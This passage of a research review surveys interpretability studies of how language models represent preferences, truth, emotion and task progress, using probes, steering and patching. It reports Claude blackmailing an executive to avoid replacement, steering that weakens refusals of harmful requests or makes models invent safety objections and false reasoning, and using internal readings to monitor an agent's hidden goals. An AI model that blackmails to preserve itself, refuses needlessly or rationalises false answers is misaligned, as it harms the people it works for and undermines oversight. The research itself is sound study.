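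*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. In every pretrained model it tested, the layer where a probe read best differed from the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. A weak effect at one layer is therefore poor evidence that a direction doesn't matter.

When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks, lowering it could stop Gemma from choosing it, but raising it gave only a small boost. On a value scale, raising a task should work as well as lowering its rival. They suggest that Gemma already puts most ordinary tasks near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to raise them. The evil persona dislikes ordinary tasks and so should leave more room, and raising a harmless task did have a clearly larger effect with that persona.

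The push, at six per cent of the state's length, may also be far larger than the usual difference between a task Gemma likes and one it avoids. In that case, steering would show that Gemma's choices are sensitive to the vector, but not that ordinary differences along it are large enough to determine which task Gemma chooses. Researchers could check by raising a task by only the amount that normally separates it from one Gemma prefers.

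Steering might make a task more likely to appear in Gemma's answer by making it more prominent, as bold type would, without changing how much Gemma values it. Gilg and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every explanation of this kind, but the vector's other effects count against this one. When they steered Gemma on open-ended prompts, pushing it down the scale led it to invent safety objections to harmless work, while pushing it up led it to assert its own preferences and turn down some work as beneath it. Greater prominence would not explain this change in attitude. Steering along the vector can also weaken Gemma's refusals of harmful requests.

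### From the tasks to a decision

Patching gives a rough idea of what happens after Gemma has read the two tasks. Gilg and colleagues ran the same pair in both orders and copied the state at the end-of-turn token from one run into the other. When they copied it at every layer, Gemma's answer flipped in 57% of about 9,600 runs. Copying it at a single layer flipped more than half of the answers at layers 28 to 34, but had almost no effect up to layer 24 or from layer 35 onwards.

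The copied state could carry the chosen task's position or its identity. To separate these, the researchers took a smaller set of runs in which patching normally flipped about 84% of answers, and replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones. Patching then flipped only about 31%. Position probably accounts for that 31%, because an instruction such as "pick the second task" would still work with new tasks. The rest of the effect seems to depend on which task Gemma preferred.

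Steering acts on the task descriptions up to about layer 26, and patching acts on the end-of-turn token in the layers just after that. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate the tasks first and then store a decision at the end of the prompt, which resembles the proposed division of labour between the orbitofrontal and cingulate cortex in monkeys. Someone who studied only the end-of-turn token in such a prompt could mistake a record of the chosen task for a measure of how good each task was.

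### One vector, several personas

Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant with six prompted personas, which the team picked from a larger set because their tastes differed. The six were a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an evil character who enjoys cruelty, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. The researchers had each persona choose between tasks and fitted a separate set of utilities to its choices.

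In all 42 combinations of training persona and test persona, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' tastes would predict. The evil persona is the most useful case because its utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.146, so guessing its tastes from the assistant's would do slightly worse than chance. But when the researchers applied the probe trained on the assistant to Gemma's activity as the evil persona, the probe's readings correlated with that persona's utilities at +0.243.

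This is good evidence that the personas share some of the machinery for preferences, but the shared part can be small. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. In the earlier write-up, the correlation for the same persona was −0.16, using a neighbouring token and layer, so even the sign may depend on details of the method.

Probes also carry over the preferences of the persona they are trained on. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one non-default persona and tested it on another, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's utilities and at only 0.43 with those of the persona Gemma was playing. Training on four personas instead of one, with the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, raised the average correlation for unseen personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

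The assistant's vector steers other personas' choices much better than it predicts them. Across the six personas, steering both tasks moved the chance of choosing the favoured one from about 5% to about 95% on average. Steering could even make the evil persona choose harmless tasks. If the vector just made Gemma follow its persona prompt more closely, it should have pushed the evil persona towards the harmful task every time.

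One explanation is that all the personas share a step that responds to the vector, but in each persona that step also receives other signals that the assistant's probe doesn't detect. Steering would then work for every persona because it acts directly on the shared step.

Outside the choice task, the vector's effect depends on the character. When the evil persona answered open-ended questions, steering in the positive direction made its answers more evil. The same steering didn't measurably change how evil the assistant's answers were. The vector therefore seems closer to "good" as the current character would judge it than to any fixed content, such as kindness or cruelty.

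Some researchers picture all of a model's personas as masks worn by one underlying agent. If that agent had preferences of its own, probes trained on different personas might all be biased towards them. Gilg and colleagues tested for this bias by removing the part of each probe's predictions that the tastes of the training and test personas could explain. What remained looked most like the mathematician's tastes, and about equally like those of the assistant, Aura and the strategist. They therefore found no sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas. This is only weak evidence against an underlying agent, because the test would probably fail to detect one whose tastes were unlike those of all seven personas.

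Because the preferences change with the persona, it is also unclear whose they are. Williams compares a model to an actor, who has to keep track of a character's pain without feeling any. On this view, the vector would represent what the character likes, and the model itself might have no preferences. Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, two of Gilg's co-authors, have argued elsewhere that any mental states would belong to the personas, in which case the personas could have real preferences.

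Williams leans towards the actor comparison because a model's character seems to depend on an explicit representation in a small part of the model's activity, and human personality doesn't seem to work that way. The vector influences what Gemma does on either view, so the two views differ less than they might seem to in predicting choices. But on both views, a probe reveals the tastes of the character Gemma is playing at the time.

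### Why the method failed on a larger model

The probe on Qwen-3.5-122B predicts utilities better than Gemma's does, yet steering along its direction has little effect. Gilg and colleagues tried six layers, and the largest change in the chance of choosing the steered task was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Steering up to 40 times as strongly raised it to 17 points at most. They used only ten pairs of tasks, so the exact figures are very uncertain, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious.

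This may be partly because Qwen is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Other researchers have found that adding a single direction has weaker effects in such models, and that methods designed for this routing can restore control.

The direction may also be good for reading but poor for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in several models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for reading was not the best for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to the *mean difference*, which for truthfulness would be the average state for true statements minus the average state for false ones. A probe gives less weight to parts of the state that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, because they add noise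 to its readings, but the model may still use those parts. An easy test would be to steer Qwen with the difference between its average states for tasks it prefers and tasks it avoids.

A third possibility is that Qwen represents how much it likes a task but makes little use of that representation when it chooses. *Represented but Not Used* (Aghzal, 2026) reports a similar gap in language model agents. A linear probe could read the value of the available actions even when the agent picked a poor one, and steering along the probe's direction had limited effects. But the changes in activity that naturally accompanied changes in value pointed to a later step that did influence the agent's choices. The failure in Qwen therefore doesn't show that its choices are independent of value, because value may influence them along a direction that the probe did not find.

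Gilg and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, so the persona was in the model's weights rather than its prompt. The probe for the ordinary assistant correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the assistant's utilities at 0.05. Each probe worked well on its own version, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71. So the two versions seem to share almost none of the directions that these probes read.

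Training a persona into a model doesn't always have this effect. In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the ordinary assistant beat the similar-tastes baseline for all 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the model. Gilg and colleagues suggest that small models may have to represent every persona's preferences in the same few directions, while larger ones have room to keep them separate. If they are right, a shared vector will be least useful in the most capable models, which developers most need to monitor. Two pilot experiments on one large model can't establish such a trend. Repeating the full comparison of seven prompted personas on Qwen would help separate the effects of size and training.

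### Does every choice depend on the vector?

Williams calls these results the strongest evidence so far for a common currency used when making decisions, rather than only in learning. That seems fair for Gemma. The vector covers many kinds of task, shifts with the model's preferences and can change its choices, although every option in the experiments was a task for the model to do. Williams adds that the null result on Qwen limits the claim, and that the vector is at most part of the mechanism, because removing it barely changed Gemma's choices.

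When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the state of every token, Gemma made the same choice as before on 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering works best. Surprisingly, removing a random direction disrupted more choices, with agreement between 75% and 96%. Perhaps random directions put weight on some of the largest numbers in Gemma's state, which a fitted probe can avoid. If so, removing the vector takes away very little activity, far less than steering adds.

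Removing one direction also leaves most of the preference information behind. Gilg and colleagues deleted the vector from recorded activity, fitted a new probe to what was left, deleted that probe's direction too, and so on. Each new probe predicted utilities almost as well as the original on familiar topics, but accuracy on unseen topics collapsed after the first deletion, so the later probes were probably relying on topic-specific features. The second direction still predicted the preferences of prompted personas about as well as the first, with median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58, so the original vector isn't the only one that follows personas.

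According to *Refit the Probe*, deleting a single probe direction can't show whether a model needs the information, because a new probe can usually still find it. When researchers erased every direction from which a linear probe could read the information, they found that the models did depend on it. Similarly, although Gemma's vector is not a bottleneck on its own, a larger set of directions that includes it might be.

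The obvious next experiment, which Gilg and colleagues acknowledge their study lacks, is to delete that larger set. Researchers would keep deleting directions until no new probe could predict Gemma's utilities, and then let it choose. They would also have to check that Gemma could still describe the tasks and do them. Otherwise, its choices might become incoherent because it had lost too much information about the options.

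Even if Gemma then chose at random, that would show only that it needs the information in those directions. To find out whether a task also affects Gemma's choices outside those directions, researchers would have to replace one task with another while keeping the activations along all of them unchanged, at every layer and token where Gemma stores that information. They could then see whether its choices still changed.

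The replacements would need to include many kinds of harmful task as well as ordinary ones, because a sample of stories and maths problems could easily miss a route that matters only for rare and dangerous requests.

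## Whether good, true and pleasant share one direction

Gilg and colleagues fitted Gemma's preference vector only to choices between tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones. Perhaps a language model has a single direction for everything that is good in some way, whether a true sentence, a kind act or a pleasant feeling. Such a direction would cover much more than a common currency for tasks. But a signal could rise for many different kinds of good without the model using it to compare them.

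### One axis for opinions, headlines and facts

Lu and colleagues tested whether language models judge with a common currency or with separate modules. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The model either chose between supporting and opposing each statement or rated its support from 0 to 9. The researchers recorded its state at the last token of the prompt, just before it answered.

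They looked for the *first principal component*, the direction along which the recorded states vary most, instead of fitting a probe to the answers. A probe can pick out a faint signal because it is trained to predict the answers, but this method finds only what dominates the model's activity. At layer 28 of 48, where the two answer formats gave the most similar directions, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variation. It correlated with the model's decisions at about 0.89, and no other component had a correlation above 0.3.

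The researchers then steered the model along this direction while it judged whether news headlines were positive or negative. Steering one way produced more "positive" judgments and steering the other way produced more "negative" ones, even though the direction came only from value statements and the headline task used different answer letters. If the model had independent modules for opinions and sentiment, changing one should have had little effect on the other.

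The model also judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, and the first component of its states in that task served as a truth axis. The states' positions along this axis and along the original direction correlated at 0.995. For sums such as 1 + 2 = 4, the correlation was 0.988. Lu and colleagues call the original direction the *valence-assent axis* because it seems to represent both what the model treats as good (valence) and what it accepts as true (assent). They found a similar axis in all eight models they tested, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

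### Value, or just "yes"?

The two directions are different, despite the correlation of 0.995. Suppose every true statement puts a model in a state near (4, 3) and every false one in a state near (−4, −3). Reading only the first entry gives about 4 or −4, and reading only the second gives about 3 or −3. These readings correlate almost perfectly, even though the two directions are at right angles. When Lu and colleagues compared the directions themselves, the similarity was 0.64 for truth and 0.56 for the pleasantness of single words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity for truth was only 0.38. Two random directions in a space with thousands of axes would have a similarity close to zero, so the directions do partly overlap.

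The two clusters of states may simply be "about to say yes" and "about to say no". Every task that produced an axis had a favourable answer (support, positive or right), and the researchers took their readings just before the model answered. The alphabet task shows this best, because some models were bad at it. Gemma-2-9B was right only 51% of the time. Its readings perfectly separated the cases where it answered "right" from those where it answered "wrong", but were much worse at separating true statements from false ones. In seven of the eight models, the readings predicted the model's answers better than they predicted the truth. Lu and colleagues largely accept this interpretation. They describe the axis as a control signal for assent, and predict that it will have little influence on a plain calculation such as 3 + 8, where there is nothing to endorse or reject.

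Agreement doesn't explain all of steering's effects, though. In another task, where the model picked one of two words, steering shifted its choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on choices between neutral words like "apple" and "banana". So steering doesn't just favour whichever option comes first. The positive and negative words also included "gain" and "loss", and it isn't obvious why a signal that only meant "yes" would affect those.

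This control still doesn't show that the axis is a value scale. Lu and colleagues added the vector at every token, so it pushed both words equally. If the axis scored each option, raising both scores equally should leave the choice unchanged, whether the options are "gain" and "loss" or "apple" and "banana". Steering seems instead to have made the model more inclined to produce positive words. Gilg and colleagues, by contrast, pushed one task up and the other down. An equivalent test here would push only "banana" up and check whether the model picks it.

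Researchers could also use statements such as "Torture is cruel" to separate value from agreement, because accepting such a statement means agreeing that something is bad. A high reading on the axis would mean that it mainly carries agreement, and a low reading would mean that it mainly carries value.

The effects on reasoning fit the agreement account better. The researchers had models explain their reasoning before answering, and steered them away from the correct answer. The models often invented reasons for the wrong answer instead of reasoning correctly and then contradicting themselves. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, one wrote that *i* comes before *h*. On a question about toads and frogs, the model stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". In all eight models, stronger steering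 away from the truth made them more likely to invent reasons on factual questions, and larger models were no more resistant. But the steering continued while the models wrote their reasons and could have pushed each sentence separately, so the experiment doesn't show that an unsteered model reaches a verdict first and then looks for reasons.

### Bad deeds and bad grammar

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences about acts that ranged from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with increasingly bad grammar. In a second set, they placed the same acts near objects with different prices, such as a $25 Casio watch or a $7,500 Omega on a nurse's wrist. The morality of an act was therefore unrelated to the grammar of the sentence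 or the price of the object. People easily made these distinctions, and their ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05.

Many models had trouble rating grammar and economic value separately from morality. On a scale from −10 to +10, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to an equally flawless sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water. Its ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with how moral the act was, and at only 0.30 with the logarithm of the object's price.

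The influence went only one way. The models' moral ratings closely followed people's and changed little in response to bad grammar or a cheap watch. If the models had a single scale for every kind of goodness, bad grammar should have lowered their moral rating of a kind act.

Cho and colleagues considered whether the models were just reacting to unusual text, since both atrocities and grammatical errors are rare. When they used sentences that were equally predictable at each level of grammar, the correlation between Qwen's moral and grammatical ratings was still 0.40. The problem also didn't depend on the number of parameters, so it doesn't seem to come from squeezing too many concepts into a small network. Large closed models did not show it in their ratings, although morality affected some smaller closed models' estimates of economic value.

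The researchers also looked for a direction inside the models for each kind of value. For morality, they took the mean difference between a model's states for 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, readings along the morality and grammar directions correlated at up to 0.75. Readings for morality and economic value correlated positively in an early layer but at −0.80 in a middle one. If both kinds of value shared a single scale, their correlation would be unlikely to change sign partway through the network.

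When the researchers intervened on the morality direction in the middle layers, Qwen's grammar ratings moved closer to people's. At the best layer, the correlation between its economic ratings and the true prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Morality can still overlap with the other kinds of value, because two quantities can overlap and be separable. Suppose a model's grammar rating is its internal grammar score plus half its morality score. Two flawless sentences both score 6 for grammar, but one describes a kind act (+6) and the other a cruel one (−6), so the model rates them 9 and 3. Without the morality score, it would rate both 6. The grammar and morality ratings overlap because the morality score contributes to both, but removing that score leaves the grammar information intact. If the model had only one score for goodness, removing it would have ruined the grammar ratings too.

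In practice, ordinary ablation did not give reliable results in the researchers' checks, so they subtracted twice as much, which reverses the reading instead of removing it. In the example, that would give ratings of 3 for the kind act and 9 for the cruel one, which is no improvement. The reversal may have worked in the model because it cancelled copies of the moral signal elsewhere in the network. The repair is still good evidence that grammar judgements don't need the moral signal, but it is weaker evidence about how the model combines the two.

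Entanglement of this kind also differs from a common currency, which would let an agent weigh different kinds of good against each other. Such an agent should still be able to recognise that a sentence about a cruel act is grammatical.

### Pleasant and unpleasant emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for valence, or pleasantness, in the emotion representations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each. To get a vector for an emotion, they averaged the model's states over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. The first principal component of these vectors accounted for 26% of their variation. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, it had a correlation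 of 0.81 with how pleasant people found them. The second component had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal, which is how intense or agitated an emotion is.

These vectors can affect what Claude says it prefers. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities, such as being trusted with something important and helping to defraud elderly people, and summarised its choices with Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens of an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change a 50% chance of choosing an activity to about 77% and 15%, respectively. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that better predicted Claude's preferences also changed them more in the same direction when used for steering. The researchers steered on only some of the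 activities, so this is better evidence about valuing options than Lu and colleagues' experiment with pairs of words.

Valence was much less useful for explaining blackmail. In one test scenario, Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" also lowered the rate, so the opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" are hard to attribute to valence, even though desperation is unpleasant and calm is pleasant.

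Arousal doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. Nervousness, like desperation, is unpleasant and agitated, yet steering away from it made blackmail more common. In those runs, Claude seemed confident and expressed few moral doubts. The effect on blackmail apparently depends on features specific to each emotion that neither of the two main components captures. Developers who monitored only the valence component could miss the states that matter most for blackmail.

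It is also often unclear whose emotion a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, and did not find that they track a lasting mood of the assistant. The model uses the same kind of representation for users and fictional characters, so a high reading for "happy" may mean only that someone in a story is happy, much like imagined valence in Byrnes's account of the brain. The functional welfare axis, which Williams discusses alongside these vectors, instead concerns how well the model's own task is going.

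### Good news and bad news at different depths

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, reports that three small language models work out pleasant and unpleasant at different depths, though we might expect similar depths if the two are ends of one scale. In each set of three prompts, someone had been accepted to their dream PhD programme, had been rejected from it, or had just received an email about it. Venkatesh patched activity from the good or bad version into a run on the neutral one, a layer at a time, and measured how strongly the model favoured words like "congratulations" as its next word. Bad news usually had its largest effect 14–27% of the way through the network, and good news 53–66% of the way through.

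Venkatesh concludes that positive and negative valence are distinct processes, not two ends of a single axis, but also mentions a simpler explanation. Words like "rejected" and "failed" may be easy to recognise without much context, so the model could detect bad news earlier and still record good and bad news along one direction later. The scoring also counts replies such as "okay" and "noted" as negative, which blurs the distinction between negative and neutral.

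Steering experiments give some support to the idea of a single direction. Venkatesh derived a direction from the good news alone and applied it to neutral prompts, such as one about borrowing a library book. Adding it made at least 92% of the prompts in each model lean positive, and subtracting it made at least 70% lean negative. The direction derived from the bad news was much less consistent, and in the smallest model it strongly produced the opposite of the intended effect.

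The order in which good and bad appear across layers also depends on how researchers measure it. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) built emotion vectors for six versions of Gemma 2 and measured how strongly each vector promoted the word for its own emotion at each layer. Positive words tended to become readable first, but negative words were more readable by the final layer. This is nearly the reverse of Venkatesh's order. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Hollowell read the vectors without intervening on the model, and a model may represent something well before that representation has much effect on the output.

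Even the depth at which valence appears varies between models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports a valence component in two small open-weight models, whose peak correlations with human ratings were 0.76 and 0.83. In Gemma-4-E4B the component was strong in the early layers and collapsed later, while in Apertus-8B it was absent early on and emerged around the middle. A researcher who looked at the same relative depth in both could find valence in one and miss it in the other.

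### What a shared direction is evidence for

When two kinds of judgement share a direction, the cause may be a regularity of language. People use "good" for deeds, sentences and watches, and happy stories share a lot of vocabulary. A network that learns which words go together will represent them similarly, whether or not it uses the similarity to evaluate anything. Cho and colleagues suspect that this causes entanglement. They found entanglement both in models trained only to predict text and in finished assistants, so later training isn't necessary to produce it.

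Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how far such regularities go using static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, which discards word order, and used the average to try to identify which of 12 emotions the character felt. The stories came from a replication of Sofroniew and colleagues' method, in which another language model was told to write them without naming the emotion. The averages identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

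Hollowell found something similar in Gemma 2. Before its first layer runs, the model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token. Emotion vectors built from those lists alone had a main component that correlated with human valence ratings at about 0.5, compared with 0.71–0.78 two thirds of the way through the network. Much of the valence component therefore seems to come from the vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this and treat the component as a check on their vectors.

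Vocabulary can't explain everything, though. Claude's "terrified" vector was more active in later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000 mg, even though only the number had changed. Barenholtz also acknowledges that static vectors have no bearing on the steering results.

A shared direction could also be a common format that the network uses to record different judgements, so that later layers can read them in the same way. The partial overlap between Lu and colleagues' axes is some evidence of this. But a shared format does not make the judgements comparable, just as storing prices and temperatures as the same type of number in a spreadsheet does not make it meaningful to add them.

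The steering experiments are evidence of *one use*, in which some later step responds to the direction regardless of what produced the signal. Steering along Lu and colleagues' axis changed verdicts on both opinions and headlines, and steering with emotion vectors changed Claude's preferences. The later step could simply make the next words more positive. The blackmail results show that this use doesn't extend to every kind of behaviour, and Cho and colleagues' results suggest that some judgements improve when the shared signal is disrupted.

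A common currency requires more than any of these, because the model has to use it to settle trade-offs. Pleasantness and truth sometimes compete in a model's answers. For example, steering Claude towards "loving" made it affirm a user's belief that their paintings predicted the future, which it would otherwise have politely questioned. To test whether the two share a scale, researchers could have a model choose between a kind answer and a more accurate one, vary how kind and how accurate they are, and check whether the readings for the two answers match whenever the model is indifferent between them.

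## Internal signals of how well a task is going

Gilg and colleagues measured how much Gemma liked each task before it started any of them. Once a model is working, it also has to judge how the attempt is going, for instance to decide whether to finish a proof or start again. Three studies from 2026 report internal signals that seem to do this. These signals may have little to do with which options a model prefers, but they are easy to mistake for a central value representation because they rise when things go well, work across many subjects and are often called "value".

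### The value of a situation and the value of an option

In reinforcement learning, a *value function* gives the total reward an agent can expect from its current situation onwards:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here *r*₁ is the next reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a model has three steps left on a maths problem and an 80% chance of solving it, which would earn it 1 point. If γ is 0.9, the value of its situation is 0.9² × 0.8 ≈ 0.65. If γ is 1, the value is the chance of success, 0.8.

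Progress value is the estimated chance that the model's current attempt will succeed. Suppose that at the start of a problem the model could use algebra, with an 80% chance of success, or geometry, with a 30% chance. Those two numbers are option values. The option value of algebra is the progress value the model would have after starting on it. But a signal that tracks only the current attempt doesn't provide values for attempts the model hasn't begun. Halfway through the geometry, the signal might be 0.3 whether or not algebra would have been better.

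Progress value also doesn't determine which task is worth doing. A model might be 95% likely to fill in a tax form correctly and only 40% likely to write a good poem, and still prefer to write the poem.

### An axis built from guessing games

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a progress signal in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They used a game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or naming a musical instrument. After each attempt, the player sees only +1 or −1. Eventually the player works out the criterion and then gets every later paragraph right on the first attempt.

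Suppose a player has worked out that the text needs a dash and writes "The train was late – but we caught the ferry." The text meets the criterion once the dash appears, so success is certain from that point on. For each game, the researchers subtracted the model's average state over the tokens before that point from its average state over the tokens after it. They then averaged the results over 300 games with 50 criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the games in Qwen's style so that the researchers could control when the player worked out the criterion.

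They then tested the axis on 25 new criteria. At the best layers, a random token from after the criterion was met had a higher reading than a random token from before it at least 95% of the time. But the tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so a signal for position would do well too, and the results from other subjects are better evidence.

Qwen attempted 455 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, and the researchers asked it whether it thought its answer was correct. Readings along the axis just before it replied helped predict whether it would say yes. While Qwen was solving the problems, readings dropped sharply just before it backtracked with a phrase such as "Wait". Steering upwards made backtracking rarer and Qwen more optimistic about partial solutions, and steering downwards did the opposite. When the researchers asked whether a solution was *incorrect*,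 steering upwards made Qwen say yes less often, so the axis is not just a signal for agreement.

Jiang and colleagues also compared readings on correct and corrupted solutions to 225 programming problems. The correct version usually scored higher. The gap was largest when they had shuffled the lines (about 1.05 standard deviations) and next largest when they had replaced the variable names with single letters (0.69), even though code with single-letter names still works. Bugs and syntax errors, which do break a program, were harder to distinguish from correct code. The axis therefore seems to respond partly to how normal the code looks, though odd-looking code may also be a fair sign that an attempt is going badly.

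The axis gives a reading even before the model attempts a task. Among prompts from real users, readings were highest for requests to extract particular facts from a text in a fixed format, and lowest for open-ended or politically sensitive prompts, such as "is Taiwan China?" The version of Qwen trained only to predict text did not show this pattern, so later training must have produced it.

### Liking a word and being confident in it

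To see how preference training changes the axis, the researchers used DPO to train 50 versions of Qwen, each to pick a different favourite word, such as "accordion", from lists of four or five items. They then put each option into the model's answer and took a reading on the axis. The favourite had the highest reading in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% after training.

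The change extended beyond what the researchers had trained. Readings on the favourite word also rose in ordinary sentences. When a model had to use its favourite word in variable names, it wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as it did when steered upward. Other kinds of training shifted the axis too. Fine-tuning Qwen on one set of maths or science questions raised its readings on the answers to unseen questions from the same set, but not on answers to questions from a different set.

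However, the axis does not seem to determine which word a model picks. After training, the models chose their favourite word 88% of the time, so in more than half of all trials they must have chosen it when another word had a higher reading.

In a control experiment, training barely changed the favourite's readings in the user's message, where the options appear before the model has answered. The favourite had the highest reading in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% afterwards. Jiang and colleagues also steered one option's tokens in the user's message upwards, much as Gilg and colleagues had done with task descriptions. Qwen did not choose that option more often, and strong steering in either direction made it choose the option less. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in its own course, not how desirable an option is.

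The same games also produced a direction that did affect choice. The researchers found this *boundary axis* by comparing the paragraph in which the player first meets the criterion with the next paragraph, which the player writes after receiving its first +1. When they raised an option along this axis in the user's message, Qwen chose it 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Preference training also raised the favourite's readings on this axis in both the message and the answer. Qwen therefore seems to represent something like option value separately from progress value, at least for words in a list.

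The separation could be less clean than this suggests. A rise of about six percentage points is small compared with the near-total control that steering gave over Gemma's choices. The researchers also read the two axes at different layers, the value axis at layer 21 and the boundary axis at layer 19. In Gemma, steering worked only in a limited band of layers, so the value axis may have failed partly because Qwen had already used the options by layer 21. Steering along both axes at several layers would settle whether the choice of layer mattered.

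Jiang and colleagues suggest that the value axis could help reveal a model's goals without relying on the model's reports. The favourite-word results show how this might work. If training a model to want something raises the reading when the model gets it, developers can look for whatever raises the reading. For example, if the reading rose each time a coding agent left a security hole, developers would have reason to suspect that the agent meant to leave one. But the favourite word came top in only about a third of trials, so a reading that didn't rise would offer little reassurance.

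### Reward and punishment in an emoji maze

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, started with training instead. They wanted to reward a model for something with no emotional associations, so they built a maze out of emojis for a ruler, a rolodex and a receipt. At each step, the model received its position and the emojis around it, and replied with a compass direction. One emoji brought a reward, another a penalty, and the third was an ordinary path. Africa's replication of the study, *functional-wellbeing*, gives the amounts as +20, −10 and −0.1.

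After training, the researchers computed a reward vector by averaging the model's states over runs that ended on the rewarded emoji and subtracting the average over the other runs. They computed a punishment vector the same way for the punished emoji. Africa reports that the two vectors were nearly opposite, with a similarity of about −0.85 (−1 would be exactly opposite).

Some of this opposition comes from how the vectors are calculated. If the average states for the three kinds of run were equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, subtracting the average of the other two from each would give vectors with a similarity of −0.5, even if reward and punishment had no special relationship. The observed −0.85 is much more negative. The vectors also stay nearly opposite when both calculations subtract only the average for runs that ended on the path, whereas an equilateral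 triangle would then give +0.5.

The replication is more mixed. Africa found a similarity of −0.86 in Qwen3-14B but only −0.54 in Qwen3-4B, which is hardly stronger than the triangle would produce. The similarity was +0.09 in a Llama model that had not mastered the maze and +0.15 early in Qwen3-14B's training, so the opposition seems to develop as a model learns the maze.

The vectors also affected behaviour in settings unrelated to the maze. Steering towards punishment made models describe themselves more negatively, doubt their answers, refuse more requests and fall into loops of self-correction on maths problems. Steering towards reward had the opposite effects. On maths and general-knowledge questions, the model's internal states lay further towards reward when its answer was right, even among answers given with equal confidence.

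Swapping the rewarded and punished emojis produced the same effects, so the effects can't come from the meanings of the ruler and rolodex emojis. *How's it going?*, another version of the paper, lists further controls for model size, model family and training algorithm.

Most surprisingly, the vectors also steered models that had never been in the maze, and similar effects appeared in models trained only to predict text. Han and colleagues conclude that training in the maze recruited an existing axis rather than creating a new one. In their interpretation, the axis tracks whether things are going well or badly for the model, given what it is trying to achieve. They call this *functional welfare*, without claiming that the model experiences anything. The effects mostly remained when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples instead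 of rewards.

This weakens any claim that the axis stores the model's own past rewards. A model trained only to predict text has never received a reward. But its training text describes many people whose plans succeeded or failed, and predicting what they do next requires some estimate of how things are going for them.

### Whether the welfare axis is a common currency

Williams reports that Han and colleagues compare their axis to the common currency that Levy and Glimcher described in the brain. The axis applies one scale to mazes, arithmetic and general knowledge. But a common currency must also be used to compare options during a choice or to learn from their results, and Williams finds no evidence of either use.

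If the axis guided choices, it should have a separate value for each direction the model could take at a junction. The study reports no such values. The researchers took their vectors from the ends of runs, when the model was stepping onto the final emoji. In arithmetic, they measured the axis just after telling the model whether it was right. In both cases, the axis reflects an outcome that has happened or is about to.

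If an axis guides learning, the model's value on it should affect what the model does later. Training doesn't need such a signal inside the model, because a separate program does the scoring, but the model could still use one to learn within a conversation. Jiang's guessing game would be a good place to test this. After the player receives a −1, researchers could raise the value on the axis and see whether the player keeps its mistaken guess about the criterion.

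Williams also offers a more favourable interpretation, in which the model chooses only between carrying on and trying something else. The axis would represent how much better it is to carry on, and the model would switch when the reading fell below some threshold. This interpretation fits the backtracking results for both axes. The maze can't test it, because each path emoji turns into the punished one after a visit, so the model can't retrace its steps.

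A better test would hold the current attempt constant and change the alternative. Suppose a model is halfway through a long proof when the user mentions a much easier method. The proof is going no worse than before, but carrying on with it is now less worthwhile. If the signal falls, it represents the comparison between carrying on and switching, and if it doesn't change, it only tracks progress.

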